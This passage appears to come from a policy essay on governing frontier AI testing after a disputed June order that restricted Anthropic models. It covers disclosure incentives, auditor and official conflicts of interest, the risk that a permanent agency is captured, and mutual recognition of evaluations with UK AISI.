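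The plan may also lead companies to stop sharing information with CAISI, a risk the Atlantic Council itself warns about. A developer that reports a serious jailbreak in its own model would get expert help but could lose the product for a month, whereas if it said nothing, it might fix the fault before anyone noticed. Companies would then take a greater risk by being honest. To address this, the Atlantic Council proposes that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

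If testing of the most capable models were compulsory, a company would gain less by keeping quiet about a fault. Another approach comes from aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and controllers and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use the reports to punish them. A similar system for AI could protect a company from penalties for a fault it reported promptly, while still letting the government restrict the model if the danger was urgent. Anonymity would be harder to promise, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

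### Conflicts of interest

Amazon, which made the accusation in June, stood to lose from a shutdown because it had invested in Anthropic, and to gain because it competed with Anthropic. An official relying only on Amazon's word would have to know which interest was stronger, but a tester who repeated the experiment could mostly ignore Amazon's interests. A review body should therefore accept reports from rivals and record their interests, but never let them run the confirming test.

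The usual problem with private auditors is that they depend on developers for their next contract, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Even a nonprofit can depend on developers. Hatheway notes that METR receives early access and computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. This does not mean that METR's results are wrong, and its GPT-5.6 Sol report was unflattering, but a company that disliked such a report could give METR less access or fewer credits next time.

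Good evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared ordinary audits, in which factories chose and paid the auditor, with a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show which mattered most, and a smokestack is much easier to measure than a language model. Still, AI developers could pay into a similar fund without choosing their own examiners.

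Officials can have conflicts too. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior research official, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the dispute over military use of its models. Michael now sits on the Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has told AI companies to report incidents to the government. Anthropic may therefore have to describe its failures to a body that includes Michael. A judge who had said such things about a litigant would be expected to step aside, and it would be reasonable to expect the same of an official deciding whether to restrict a company's model.

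Conflict-of-interest rules can also exclude the people a tester most needs, because most people with the relevant expertise have worked for a developer. Burns lost his post because of his earlier job at Anthropic, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. Ball suggests making auditors' staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently left the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A government tester could also temporarily bar new staff from assessing their former employer, which would address the conflict while letting them do other work.

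### Whether a permanent body would be easier to capture

Critics of a new agency expect either the industry or the president to take control of it. Companies would have a permanent agency to lobby, and agency staff who hoped to work for a developer might go easy on it. Large developers might also welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. If the agency then made a bad decision, its legal authority and technical reputation would make the decision harder to challenge.

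Rasser replies that the improvised system is worse. In June an untested claim from one company helped take another company's product off the market, which he calls "the very definition of capture". Transformer describes the June decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Afterwards, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access, and a company without such contacts would have had no one to ask for that help.

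This reply shows that private influence can still get in without an agency. It does not prove that an agency would do better, since a badly designed one could give the same people a more respectable way to get what they want. The case for an agency is strongest if it has to publish its methods and findings. Lobbyists might still influence it, but outsiders could compare how it treated two companies and notice if one got an easier test. They cannot make that comparison when the influence happens in telephone calls. Ball's competing auditors would reduce the danger that one captured regulator controls everything, though they would give developers more chances to find a lenient auditor.

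### Tests that allies accept

Rasser also wants the United States and its allies to work towards recognising each other's reviews, which could save developers from repeating the same month of testing in several countries. CAISI and UK AISI already have an agreement to share research and model testing. Transformer notes that the reports published by OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but an American reviewer would benefit from seeing the British results.

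A government could accept another government's measurement without accepting the decision based on it. If UK AISI found that a model completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, CAISI could accept that figure while American officials set a different limit. The institutes would need to agree on the tasks, the scoring and the effort put into the test, and confirm that they had the same version of the model.

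A foreign institute could also provide the second opinion that was missing in June. UK AISI does not answer to the White House, so American officials would find it harder to influence its findings. But it is not independent of its own government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Britain might also have commercial or diplomatic reasons to please an American company or administration.

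The United States has recently, reportedly, asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers have finished. The June order was a more basic obstacle because it required a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Read literally, it also barred British government testers from checking the claim used to justify it. Any future order would need to exempt them.
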